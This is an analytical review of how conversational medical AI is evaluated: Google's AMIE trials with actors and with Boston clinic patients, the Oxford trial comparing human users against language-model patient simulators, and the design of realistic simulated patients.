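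But the item combines four acts in one mark, and a model can acknowledge a concern that the patient has just typed without detecting anything. The patient-centred form combines nine behaviours in a single rating for gathering information, including asking for the patient's own view of the illness, asking open questions and summarising. A system could fail to ask for the patient's view and still get a good mark by doing well on the other eight. None of the forms has anyone write down what the patient believed and check whether AMIE had worked it out.

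### Why AMIE scored higher

Because they communicated by text chat, the physicians and patients could not hear each other's tone of voice or see each other's facial expressions. Tu and colleagues accept that this may have put the physicians at an unfair disadvantage. Doctors write to patients mostly about matters such as repeat prescriptions and test results, and few interview new patients by live chat. The physicians had two practice sessions, while Google had trained AMIE for exactly this kind of conversation, partly on simulated dialogues.

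AMIE also wrote considerably more than the physicians and laid its replies out more clearly. Tu and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken this as a sign of time and care, since patients tend to be more satisfied with doctors who spend longer with them. AMIE may deserve some of that credit, because a fuller explanation is often better. But length has little to do with human modelling, and it may have undermined the blinding by helping raters guess which transcript came from a machine. A researcher could test the effect of length and layout by having a language model expand the physicians' replies to match AMIE's, without changing what they asked or advised, and then repeating the ratings.

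The trial provides no evidence that AMIE learned more from the actors than the physicians did. The actors typed about as many words to AMIE as to the physicians, and AMIE diagnosed the cases about as accurately from the physicians' transcripts as from its own. Its diagnostic advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting the answers better, not from asking better questions. However, this analysis would miss some useful disclosures that take few words and don't help with the diagnosis, such as a patient saying "I'd lose my job."

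AMIE's design gives another reason for caution. It produced each reply in three steps. It first summarised the patient's symptoms, history and demographic details, listed possible diagnoses and noted what information was missing. It then drafted a reply, and finally revised the draft against criteria such as factual accuracy, avoiding repetition, clear formatting and showing empathy. The published description of the first step does not mention the patient's fears or beliefs, and empathy appears among the criteria for revising the text. This design seems likely to produce surface conformity, but it does not prove it, since a language model may represent a patient's fear without being instructed to write it down.

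### Return visits and video

Google's later study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the simulated trials by comparing a version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. AMIE did about as well as the physicians on treatment and ordering tests, and better in some respects, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*. Follow-up visits could be a good test of human modelling, because the doctor may have to work out why the patient never took the tablets, but the main results concern the quality of the medical management.

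In August 2026, Google announced that AMIE could also hold simulated consultations by live video (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*). Unlike text chat, video conveys tone of voice and facial expression.

### Real patients in Boston

From April to November 2025, patients with an urgent care appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston could chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. The study's preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), reports that 114 patients started a chat and 100 completed it. Two missed their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis. *The Lancet* published the study in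 October 2026.

The actors had rated a different system, also called AMIE. That first AMIE was a version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, with additional medical training. The Boston version used Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions and no additional medical training. Halfway through the study, the researchers switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays.

The study excluded people with mental health complaints, people who needed emergency care, pregnant patients, and anyone whose medical record did not list English as their main language. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the chats were supervised by video call and screen sharing. Most of these restrictions are sensible in a first safety study, but they remove many of the people who are hardest to understand. A patient who is frightened, depressed or speaking a second language would be a much harder test of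 AMIE's ability to model people than a fluent patient with a sore knee. In the earlier work, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for simulated patients with low English literacy.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk or distressed, if the conversation might lead to harm, or if the patient asked. None of the supervisors had to stop a chat, but they did correct or add to some. The preprint counted three such remarks, including one correcting AMIE for placing a patient's past surgery in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared after the study came out in *The Lancet*, reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats and mentions one made-up statement.

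The study had only one arm, so every patient talked to AMIE and none had the same conversation with a nurse or filled in an ordinary form. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), therefore somewhat overstates the evidence. Ten of the patients' doctors said in interviews that rapport came more quickly when patients had used AMIE first. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether they were right, or whether another kind of preparation would have worked as well.

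Brodeur and colleagues compared written diagnoses and plans from AMIE and the clinic's doctors. They first had a language model rewrite both sets in the same format and cut the diagnosis lists to equal length. Physician raters judged the plans equal in 47 cases, preferred the doctor's in 26 and AMIE's in 25. AMIE's clear lead in the first trial did not reappear when the writing looked alike and the doctors could work in their usual way. The result does not isolate the effect of format, because the doctors had also seen the patient and could read AMIE's transcript.

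### What the physicians and the patients thought

Eight internists rated the conversations, three to each, and the median counted. Their ratings were close to perfect.

| Item rated by physicians | Very favourable | Favourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking and addressing concerns | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirming the patient's understanding | 96 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 96 | 1 | 1 |
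| Showing empathy | 92 | 5 | 1 |
| Responding to emotions | 87 | 9 | 2 |
| Fostering the relationship | 85 | 12 | 1 |
| Gathering information | 84 | 11 | 3 |

The few unfavourable ratings concerned gaps in the medical, family or medication history. With marks this high, the form can hardly distinguish AMIE's better conversations from its worse ones. The raters knew they were judging an AI system, since the study included no human chats and the questions on the form referred to "the AI". The eight raters' initials, as given in the preprint, match names on its author list.

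AMIE received the top rating for seeking and addressing concerns in all 98 conversations, the first figure in the table. But a physician reading a transcript can see only the concerns that the patient typed. If a woman booked an appointment about a cough and never mentioned that she was worried about lung cancer, the transcript would look complete and the rater would have no reason to lower the score. The specialists in the first trial had the scenario pack, so they could have checked the conversation against any worry written into the role, whereas in the clinic only the patient knew about a worry she hadn't mentioned.

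The patients gave lower ratings than the physicians on all four PACES items that both groups answered. Most patients still rated AMIE favourably on each of these items and on the relationship checklist. They also gave it high marks for politeness, listening and explaining on the GMC questionnaire, where fewer than 10% of ratings on any item were unfavourable. But fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy.

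Burt and colleagues found the opposite in English general practice, and thought that some patients were reluctant to criticise their own doctor. The difference may partly be because patients have no long relationship with a research chatbot to protect. It may also be because some patients had worries that AMIE missed, though this cannot be established from the ratings alone.

The patients' ratings were also lower than actors' ratings in earlier studies, even though the newer version of AMIE ran on a stronger model. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect basic limits of testing with actors. The physicians' ratings, however, were higher than in the simulated trial. Whether that trial predicted AMIE's performance in the clinic therefore depends on whose ratings one uses.

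Several features of the study may have raised the patients' ratings. The patients knew that a physician was watching, and they received $25, later $50, for taking part. They also filled in the questionnaire after a debriefing in which the supervisor answered questions and corrected errors, so their ratings of how well their concerns were addressed may partly reflect the supervisor's help.

In interviews with 20 of the patients, many called AMIE empathetic and said it made them feel understood. That feeling has some value to a patient, but people can feel understood by someone who has misread them. The supervisors mentioned a related risk that AMIE might validate health anxiety too readily. An anxious patient may like having the fear confirmed and rate AMIE highly for empathy, even though a doctor who understood the fear might have tried to reduce it.

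### Two patients who wanted to talk about something else

Two patients left the study partway through their chats because the conversation turned to an excluded subject, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Both patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint recorded for their appointment.

These are the only reported cases in the AMIE studies where a real patient's stated reason for coming is known to have differed from the true one. They are close to what a test of hidden concerns is meant to examine, and the true reason came out while the patient was talking to AMIE. AMIE may have noticed that something did not fit and asked about it, or the patients may have given the booking staff a more convenient reason and then raised the true one in their first message to AMIE. The preprint does not report which happened, and the analysis excludes both conversations.

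Excluding them followed the study's rules and was probably right for safety. But there may have been more than two mismatches, since Brodeur and colleagues learned of these only because the real subject was one the study didn't allow. A patient who booked about back pain but was really worried about cancer would have stayed in the study, and the mismatch would not have been counted. The researchers could have counted such cases by asking patients afterwards what they had most wanted to talk about and comparing the answers with AMIE's summaries for their doctors.

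### A harsher verdict on ordinary chatbots

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, August 2026) gives a much less favorable picture of language models in conversation with people. Two experts rated 12 conversations from a collection of 1,800 in which members of the public had acted out a medical scenario and asked a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for help. They used an instrument designed for selecting medical students and adapted for text, with scales for sensitivity, structuring, non-intrusiveness and non-hostility.

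The chatbots were polite, and GPT-4o got a positive rating for non-hostility in all four of its conversations. They did worst on structuring, which covers asking targeted questions at the right time and checking that the patient has understood. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 got a positive rating for it in any of their eight conversations. For sensitivity, GPT-4o got one positive rating out of four and Llama 3 got two out of four.

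The experts' comments are more informative than the ratings. The models would say they were sorry to hear about the first symptom but offer no sympathy later, when they were giving the user alarming news. One participant played a new mother who was exhausted and short of breath, and the chatbot told her that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack without acknowledging how frightening that might be. Surface conformity, in the form of a learned habit of sympathising with complaints, would produce this pattern. A system that represented the user's fear would be expected to say more when the fear was likely to be greatest.

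Such phrases influenced the experts' ratings too. They gave one conversation a clearly positive mark for sensitivity, partly because the chatbot suggested that it and the user might work out the cause of the pain together. Two replies later, the chatbot sent a blank message.

Amelung and colleagues chose some of the longest conversations in the collection but did not compare them with short ones, so the study does not show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The study also covered only twelve conversations, with general-purpose chatbots from 2024. AMIE had instructions to take a history in stages and to check its summary with the patient before giving an assessment, which is most of what the older chatbots failed to do. The difference in structuring may come largely from those instructions, and newer models may not need them. Sensitivity is harder to compare because nobody has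 rated AMIE's conversations on this instrument or the chatbots' conversations on AMIE's forms.

### Which links of the chain the studies test

In Kane's terms, the first trial is strongest on scoring and generalization. Three specialists marked each consultation on published criteria, and the trial used 159 scenarios, many more than the number of stations in an ordinary OSCE. The results generalize to adults who can describe a physical complaint in writing, since the trial left out psychiatry and children's medicine. Nearly all the scenarios involved a disease, while much of primary care is ruling disease out.

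The Boston study bears on extrapolation, and few developers of medical AI have used the same forms with both simulated and real patients. But it provides only one data point. Tamblyn and colleagues could show that examination scores predicted complaints because they had over 3,000 doctors with different scores. Google has tested only one system in the clinic, and it was a different version from the one in the first trial.

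The strength of the last link, from the score to a decision or a claim about an underlying ability, depends on the decision or claim. The Boston results give a hospital some reason to continue supervised trials. They provide very little evidence about whether AMIE represents what its patients believe, which neither this study nor any of the others was designed to test.

The Boston researchers had unusually good material for the purpose, because they logged the working notes AMIE kept throughout each conversation, including a running summary of the patient. They used the logs to follow its diagnoses from one message to the next, and found that its confidence rose over the conversation whether or not its final diagnosis was right. The logs could also be searched for any record of what the patient was afraid of. If the patients had written down their main worry before the chat, the researchers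 could have checked whether it appeared in AMIE's notes, and whether AMIE's questions changed when it did.

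## The Oxford trial that compared simulated users with people

Google tested AMIE with people, first actors and then clinic patients. A patient simulator is far cheaper, but developers who use one assume that a system that does well with it will also do well with people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by giving the same medical cases to members of the public and to a patient simulator. Amelung and colleagues took their twelve conversations from the 1,800 that this trial produced.

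### The methods the trial adapted

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, describe CRAFT-MD, which Alaa and colleagues saw as an effort to improve construct validity. A patient simulator receives a written case and answers questions about it in lay terms. The model under test asks questions until it is confident of a diagnosis. A grader model then compares that diagnosis with the correct one, and physicians review a sample of the conversations.

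Johri and colleagues used 2,000 cases, most of them from the American medical licensing exam. With four answer options to choose from, GPT-4 was right 82.0% of the time when it read the case and 62.7% when it had to gather the facts through conversation. Given only the simulator's opening description, it scored 52.0%, so its own questions added about 11 points.

CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two or three days, plus 15 or 16 hours of expert review. Johri and colleagues estimate that the same work would take about 1,150 hours with human patients and raters.

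The reviewing physicians check whether the simulator invented symptoms, answered appropriately and avoided medical jargon. A simulator could pass these checks and still give a much more complete and orderly account of its illness than patients do.

In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) added a third model that supplies test results when the doctor model orders them. They also varied the patient simulator while keeping GPT-4 as the doctor. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 52% of cases when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. These differences are small. Simulators may also refuse a difficult role. When the instructions called for gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations.

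Researchers still use these methods. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes AgentClinic's cases, and *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for testing triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India.

### What people did with the models

For the Oxford trial, three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and emergencies, from a cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

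Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through one or two scenarios as though they were the patient. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers.

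| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

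On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did worse than people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the answer key. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that replies with a long list has more chances to match.

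### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the person began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

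Two people playing the patient with bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages, although only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed. The advice to the first person was still dangerous, because the other symptoms were alarming enough to warrant emergency care. GPT-4o would probably have avoided this mistake if it had asked how the headache began.

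The models also misused information that people gave them. In two conversations, the model expanded on one incidental term in the person's message ("Saudi Arabia" in one case). In two others, it started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the person gave more detail.

More information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of people's final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One person explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed pretty confident.

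Modelling what each person knew and believed could have helped in two ways. People leave out a symptom because they do not know it matters, and a doctor who realises this will ask about it. Several people in the trial also asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause. A doctor who recognises that a patient already believes an explanation can address it directly. But a language model could also avoid many of these omissions by working through a fixed list of questions, without representing what any particular person believed.

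### The simulation, step by step

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the people. They gave it the scenario, the two questions the people had answered and a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. In the prompt, they told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, put the scenario's terms into lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. GPT-4o started a conversation with one of the three models, and the two exchanged messages until GPT-4o answered the questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

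The simulator chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human figures. The models alone had averaged 56.3% on the course of action and 94.9% on conditions, so the simulation reproduced none of the drop seen with human users on the first measure and a little over half of it on the second.

The simulator's results also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 pairs of scenario and model, it chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. If each run had been independent with a 57.3% chance of success, about one pair in 250 would have had ten successes or ten failures.

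Ten runs therefore gave hardly more information than one would have. The reported margin of error for the 57.3% is 5.6 points, which assumes 300 independent conversations. For a claim about scenarios beyond these ten, it is safer to count the 30 pairs, because repeating a scenario with the same simulator doesn't add new patients. The margin is then about three times as wide.

### What the slopes mean

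To find out whether the simulation predicted the human results, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line across the ten scenarios for each model:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If the simulator matched people exactly, the slope b would be 1 and the intercept a would be 0. Suppose the simulator always gets one scenario right and another wrong. With a slope of 0.33, the line predicts that people's accuracy on the two will differ by 33 percentage points. The predicted difference disappears when the slope is zero, so a developer could not use the simulator to find the scenarios that people will get wrong.

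| Model giving advice | Slope, course of action | Implied correlation | Slope, conditions | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.0 |

Bean and colleagues report the slopes but not the correlations. They describe the simulator's scores for the course of action as only weakly predictive, which is fair if the aim is to predict how accurate people will be. But a slope also depends on how widely each set of scores is spread. When nearly all the simulated scores are 0 or 100, the slope is shallow even if the simulator roughly distinguishes the easier scenarios from the harder ones.

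A correlation, r, does not have this problem, and it follows from the slope b and its margin m. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals from ten scenarios, then

t = 2.306 × b / m  and  r = t / √(t² + 8)

where 8 is the number of scenarios minus two, and 2.306 is the standard multiplier for a 95% interval with that many. For GPT-4o, t is 2.306 × 0.33 / 0.25, or about 3.04, and r is about 0.73.

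The simulator gave some indication of which scenarios people would handle badly when choosing a course of action. The estimate is very imprecise, as the true correlation for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The simulator could not rank the scenarios because most of them tied at 0 or 100. For naming conditions, none of the three models shows a positive relationship.

These slopes don't show whether a simulator would rank systems correctly, because each slope compares scenarios within one model. Testing that would require many systems, but the trial had only three, and their users did about equally well. The results do give some reason to doubt rankings made without people. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when working alone but mentioned them most often in conversation with people, although the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

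Exam questions were no better at predicting how accurate people would be when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had an accuracy below 20%.

### Simulated customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, made a similar comparison outside medicine. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests, such as exchanging a keyboard, by talking to the customer and changing database records. Both simulated customers and people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

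The simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the failures in simulation and 24.5% of those with people. They held the customer alone responsible for 40.0% of the failures in simulation and 62.2% of those with people, who had misunderstood something or done only part of what the task required. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore underestimate the share of failures that customers cause.

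Simulated customers also understated the agent's success on some tasks. On tasks that simulated customers had never completed, Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time. Part of this gap may be a statistical artefact, since Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks by their results over five simulated runs, and a task that failed all five might well succeed on a sixth. That does not explain why Americans succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks that simulated customers completed 60% of the time.

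The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulated results differed from those of the African American Vernacular English speakers by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the Standard American English speakers. Replacing both groups with one simulator would hide the difference between them. In medicine, simulators may likewise be least accurate for the people whom the system serves worst.

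Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison on the same benchmark, with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators tended to supply all the relevant details at once and seldom showed impatience. A typical simulated customer gave a full name, email address and order number, while a typical person only asked for help with a return.

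If patient simulators do the same, they would make getting information from patients look easier than it is. A doctor model that never asks how a headache began would still get this information from a simulator that always mentions it.

### Objections to the Oxford result

Bean and colleagues used a plain prompt that gave the simulator no personality and no reason to withhold information. Later researchers have built simulators with detailed personas or from real conversations, so the trial cannot show that simulation in general fails to predict human results. It does count against the standard method of the time, which researchers still use.

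It is also hard to make simulators more realistic by changing their prompts. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a GPT-5-mini prompt to correct the differences they had found between the simulator and people. The new prompt made some features more human but lowered the simulator's overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, its results moved closer to those of some groups of people and further from those of others.

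The trial used models from 2024, which affects some findings more than others. The 34.5% figure is a poor guide to what people would achieve with a current model, which may ask better questions and explain its answers more clearly. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models or published a reply to it.

The closest study is *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026). They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and argued that an exam-style format had caused many of the errors in another study of medical triage. But they wrote the patients' messages themselves and had no human users, so their results don't show how people would do with those models.

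The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a newer model would be a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably behave more like human customers. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that simulated psychiatric patients varied less than real respondents, even with larger models, reasoning, published personas or different prompts. This suggests that the uniformity in the Oxford simulation was not peculiar to GPT-4o.

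Simulation may still predict some human responses well. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated "twins". Zhou and colleagues say that each setting, including clinical conversation, needs its own comparison with people.

The people in the Oxford trial were also playing a role. They were paid £2.25 to work from a page of text describing symptoms, such as a headache, that they did not have. Clinic patients like those who used AMIE in Boston know their symptoms from experience and have a strong reason to describe them accurately, though they may also be frightened or embarrassed. This difference weakens any estimate from the trial of how often sick people would go wrong with a chatbot. It is a much weaker defence of the simulator, which had the same page of text and still failed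 to predict what people would do with it.

Because the participants were acting, the trial is also limited as a test of how well simulators model people. The scenarios described symptoms, daily life and medical history, and the scoring covered only conditions and the course of action. The trial did not measure how people reveal a hidden concern, or whether a simulator reveals one in the same way.

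Zhou and colleagues think developers should keep using simulators, which are still useful for fast, repeatable comparisons. They recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of systems stays the same. Testing with people need not be expensive. The 1,298 people in the Oxford trial received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

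## Language-model patients built to be realistic

Bean and colleagues used a basic patient simulator, which poorly predicted what people would do. Other researchers have tried to make simulators more realistic by basing them on medical records, giving them personalities and controlling what they reveal.

### The parts of a patient simulator

Most of these simulators have five parts: a clinical record, a persona, rules for disclosure, a dialogue loop and a consistency check. *PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, which plays a patient on a first visit to an emergency department.

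Kyung and colleagues based their simulated patients on 170 real cases from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records. They turned each case into a profile of 24 items covering demographics, social and medical history, and the current visit. They used only cases of five conditions that a doctor can plausibly recognise from conversation alone: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction and stroke.

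The persona determines how the patient talks. PatientSim varies it along four axes.

| Axis | Settings |
|---|---|
| Personality | Neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose |
| Language proficiency | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Recall of medical history | High, low |
| Cognitive confusion | Normal, high |

Patients who are not confused can have any of 36 personas, which combine six personalities, three levels of language proficiency and two levels of recall. Severe confusion is hard to tell apart from poor recall or weak language skills, so the researchers allowed only one confused persona, for a total of 37. It has a neutral personality, intermediate language proficiency and high recall.

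An overanxious patient in PatientSim sounds worried, but the profile has no category for what the patient believes or fears, so the language model has to invent the worry during the conversation. A rater then has no fixed answer to use when checking whether the doctor model identified the worry correctly.

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) assigned a disclosure level to every fact about their simulated psychiatric patients. The level determines whether the patient volunteers the fact, mentions it when the topic comes up, gives it only in answer to a direct question, or withholds it at first because it is sensitive. Psychology experts interviewed two versions of 30 cases, one with these structured profiles and one in which the same language model acted out the case notes. They flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 plain role-plays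 and 3 of the 30 structured ones. The profiles also added personality and background, so the disclosure levels may not account for the whole difference.

*ELICITED* (2026) describes a benchmark that also logs the turn in which each fact enters the conversation, so a tester can see which question prompted it.

The doctor model asks questions, and the simulator answers each one using its profile, its persona and the conversation so far. PatientSim's doctor model starts with only basic details about the patient. In *SIM-UT*, a conversation lasts at most ten turns, but the chatbot can end it sooner by passing the patient to a clinician, and the simulated user can stop when satisfied.

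To check consistency, Kyung and colleagues used a language model to sort each of the simulated patient's sentences into politeness, emotion, a question, a remark about the conversation itself, or information. The model then checked whether each informational sentence agreed with the relevant items in the patient's profile. For the version they chose, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, 98.1% of the sentences with a matching item agreed with it. But about 39% of the informational sentences contained some detail that was not in the profile. Clinicians rated the plausibility of these additions 3.91 out of 4 on average.

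VeriSim (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) is a patient simulator that checks its replies during the conversation. It splits each draft reply into separate medical claims, compares them with the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary, and rewrites the reply if a claim has no support. This lowered the rate of invented medical content from 24.2% to 6.7%, while realism ratings fell from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5.

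Both checks leave out emotion. PatientSim's check skips sentences it classes as emotional, and VeriSim's discards emotional expressions before it starts. Neither compares what patients say about their feelings with a fixed account of those feelings, although a test of human modelling depends on that comparison.

Even medical facts can be hard to check. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues planted subtle errors in simulated patients' profiles, such as replacing hypertension with prehypertension. Kappa between two human annotators was 0.73 across all the medical concepts they checked, but only 0.30 on the altered ones. A judge model's agreement with the annotators also fell, from 0.78 to 0.24.

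### Starting from real conversations

Hospital records show what was wrong with patients but seldom how they described it. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) therefore analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot. The patients differed widely in how they communicated and in the emotions they expressed. Nine of the eleven authors work at Verily Health, a company with its own consumer health assistant.

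Their simulator has separate layers for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. In the bus driver's case, the clinical content would be her palpitations and her father's heart attack, and the emotional state would be her fear of losing her job. Her strategy might be to ask for reassurance while avoiding any mention of work, and her style might be short messages without punctuation. A researcher can therefore change her style without changing her illness or her fear.

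Matos and colleagues asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and their answers were right 55% of the time. The researchers then used five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four language models judged the urgency of a patient's condition. Communication style could significantly change the result.

This finding should worry anyone who runs a triage chatbot, but it has more than one possible explanation. A model may treat the same symptoms as less serious because the patient writes casually. Or a terse patient may never mention that the pain has spread to her arm, in which case the model is working from different facts. A doctor who understood how this patient talks would ask more questions or recognise that "a bit of an ache" is strong language from her.

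The 55% shows that the conversations looked human to these graders. A simulator can produce human-looking transcripts without matching how much real patients vary or the proportions of different kinds of patients. A simulator that does both can still fail to react to a good or bad question as a patient would.

### Looking human in a transcript

If half the conversations are real, graders who guess will be right about 50% of the time. Whether 55% is better than guessing depends on how many judgments the graders made. Fifty-five correct answers out of 100 could easily be luck, but 1,100 out of 2,000 almost certainly could not.

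Average accuracy can also hide a tendency to favour one answer. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed psychology students ten excerpts with human patients and ten with patients played by GPT-4o. Students without guidance were also right 55% of the time. They recognised 78% of the human excerpts but only 32% of the simulated ones, because they judged most excerpts of both kinds to be human.

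Other students first read a short hint saying that a computer tends to be more formal, avoids "um" and repetition, and sometimes gives longer answers. Their accuracy was 68%. A realism score therefore depends on what the judges know, and a simulator that fools students may not fool people who read chatbot output every day. The human patients in this study were resident doctors playing a role, so the students did not compare the simulator with real patients.

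In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the doctor's lines from 21 acted consultations about breathing problems and compared the models' answers with those of the human role-players. The humans averaged 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but several models wrote about three times as much and one nearly seven times as much. All ten used fewer hesitations and interjections than the humans.

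The models' answers also followed the doctor's last remark more closely. On one measure of similarity in meaning between question and answer, the humans scored 0.60 and the models 0.67 to 0.73. A doctor can learn a lot when people wander off the question. Asked how long the palpitations last, the bus driver might complain about her early shifts, which would give an attentive doctor something to follow up. A simulator that sticks to the question gives the doctor model fewer such cues to notice.

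Some researchers check realism one message at a time. Two senior physicians judged 93.8% of the patient's turns plausible in an audit for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in general practice. If each turn independently had a 6.2% chance of being implausible, about 47% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one implausible turn (1 − 0.938<sup>10</sup>). A conversation can also be odd as a whole even if every message is believable.

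### Matching the spread of real patients

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with depression against a collection of human conversations. It tested 14 simulators, made by combining seven language models with two published simulation frameworks. Human patients differed considerably in how varied their vocabulary was, whereas nearly all the simulators produced patients with a uniformly rich vocabulary. Simulated patients wrote 64 to 319 words per message on average, compared with 18 for the humans.

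Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter version of one OpenAI model beat the 120-billion-parameter version in both frameworks, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be too coherent and self-aware to sound like patients. When two simulators were at least four places apart in the benchmark's ranking, the majority choice of mental health professionals matched the ranking 92% of the time. However, the benchmark measures how closely simulators resemble actors and paid volunteers portraying or discussing depression, who may differ from patients in a clinic.

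Adding more personas does not make their proportions match those of real patients. Of PatientSim's 37 personas, only 7 have a neutral personality and 18 have poor recall of their medical history, because of how the designers combined the settings. The personas are useful for finding which patients a system handles badly, but an equally weighted average over them does not estimate how the system would do in any real emergency department.

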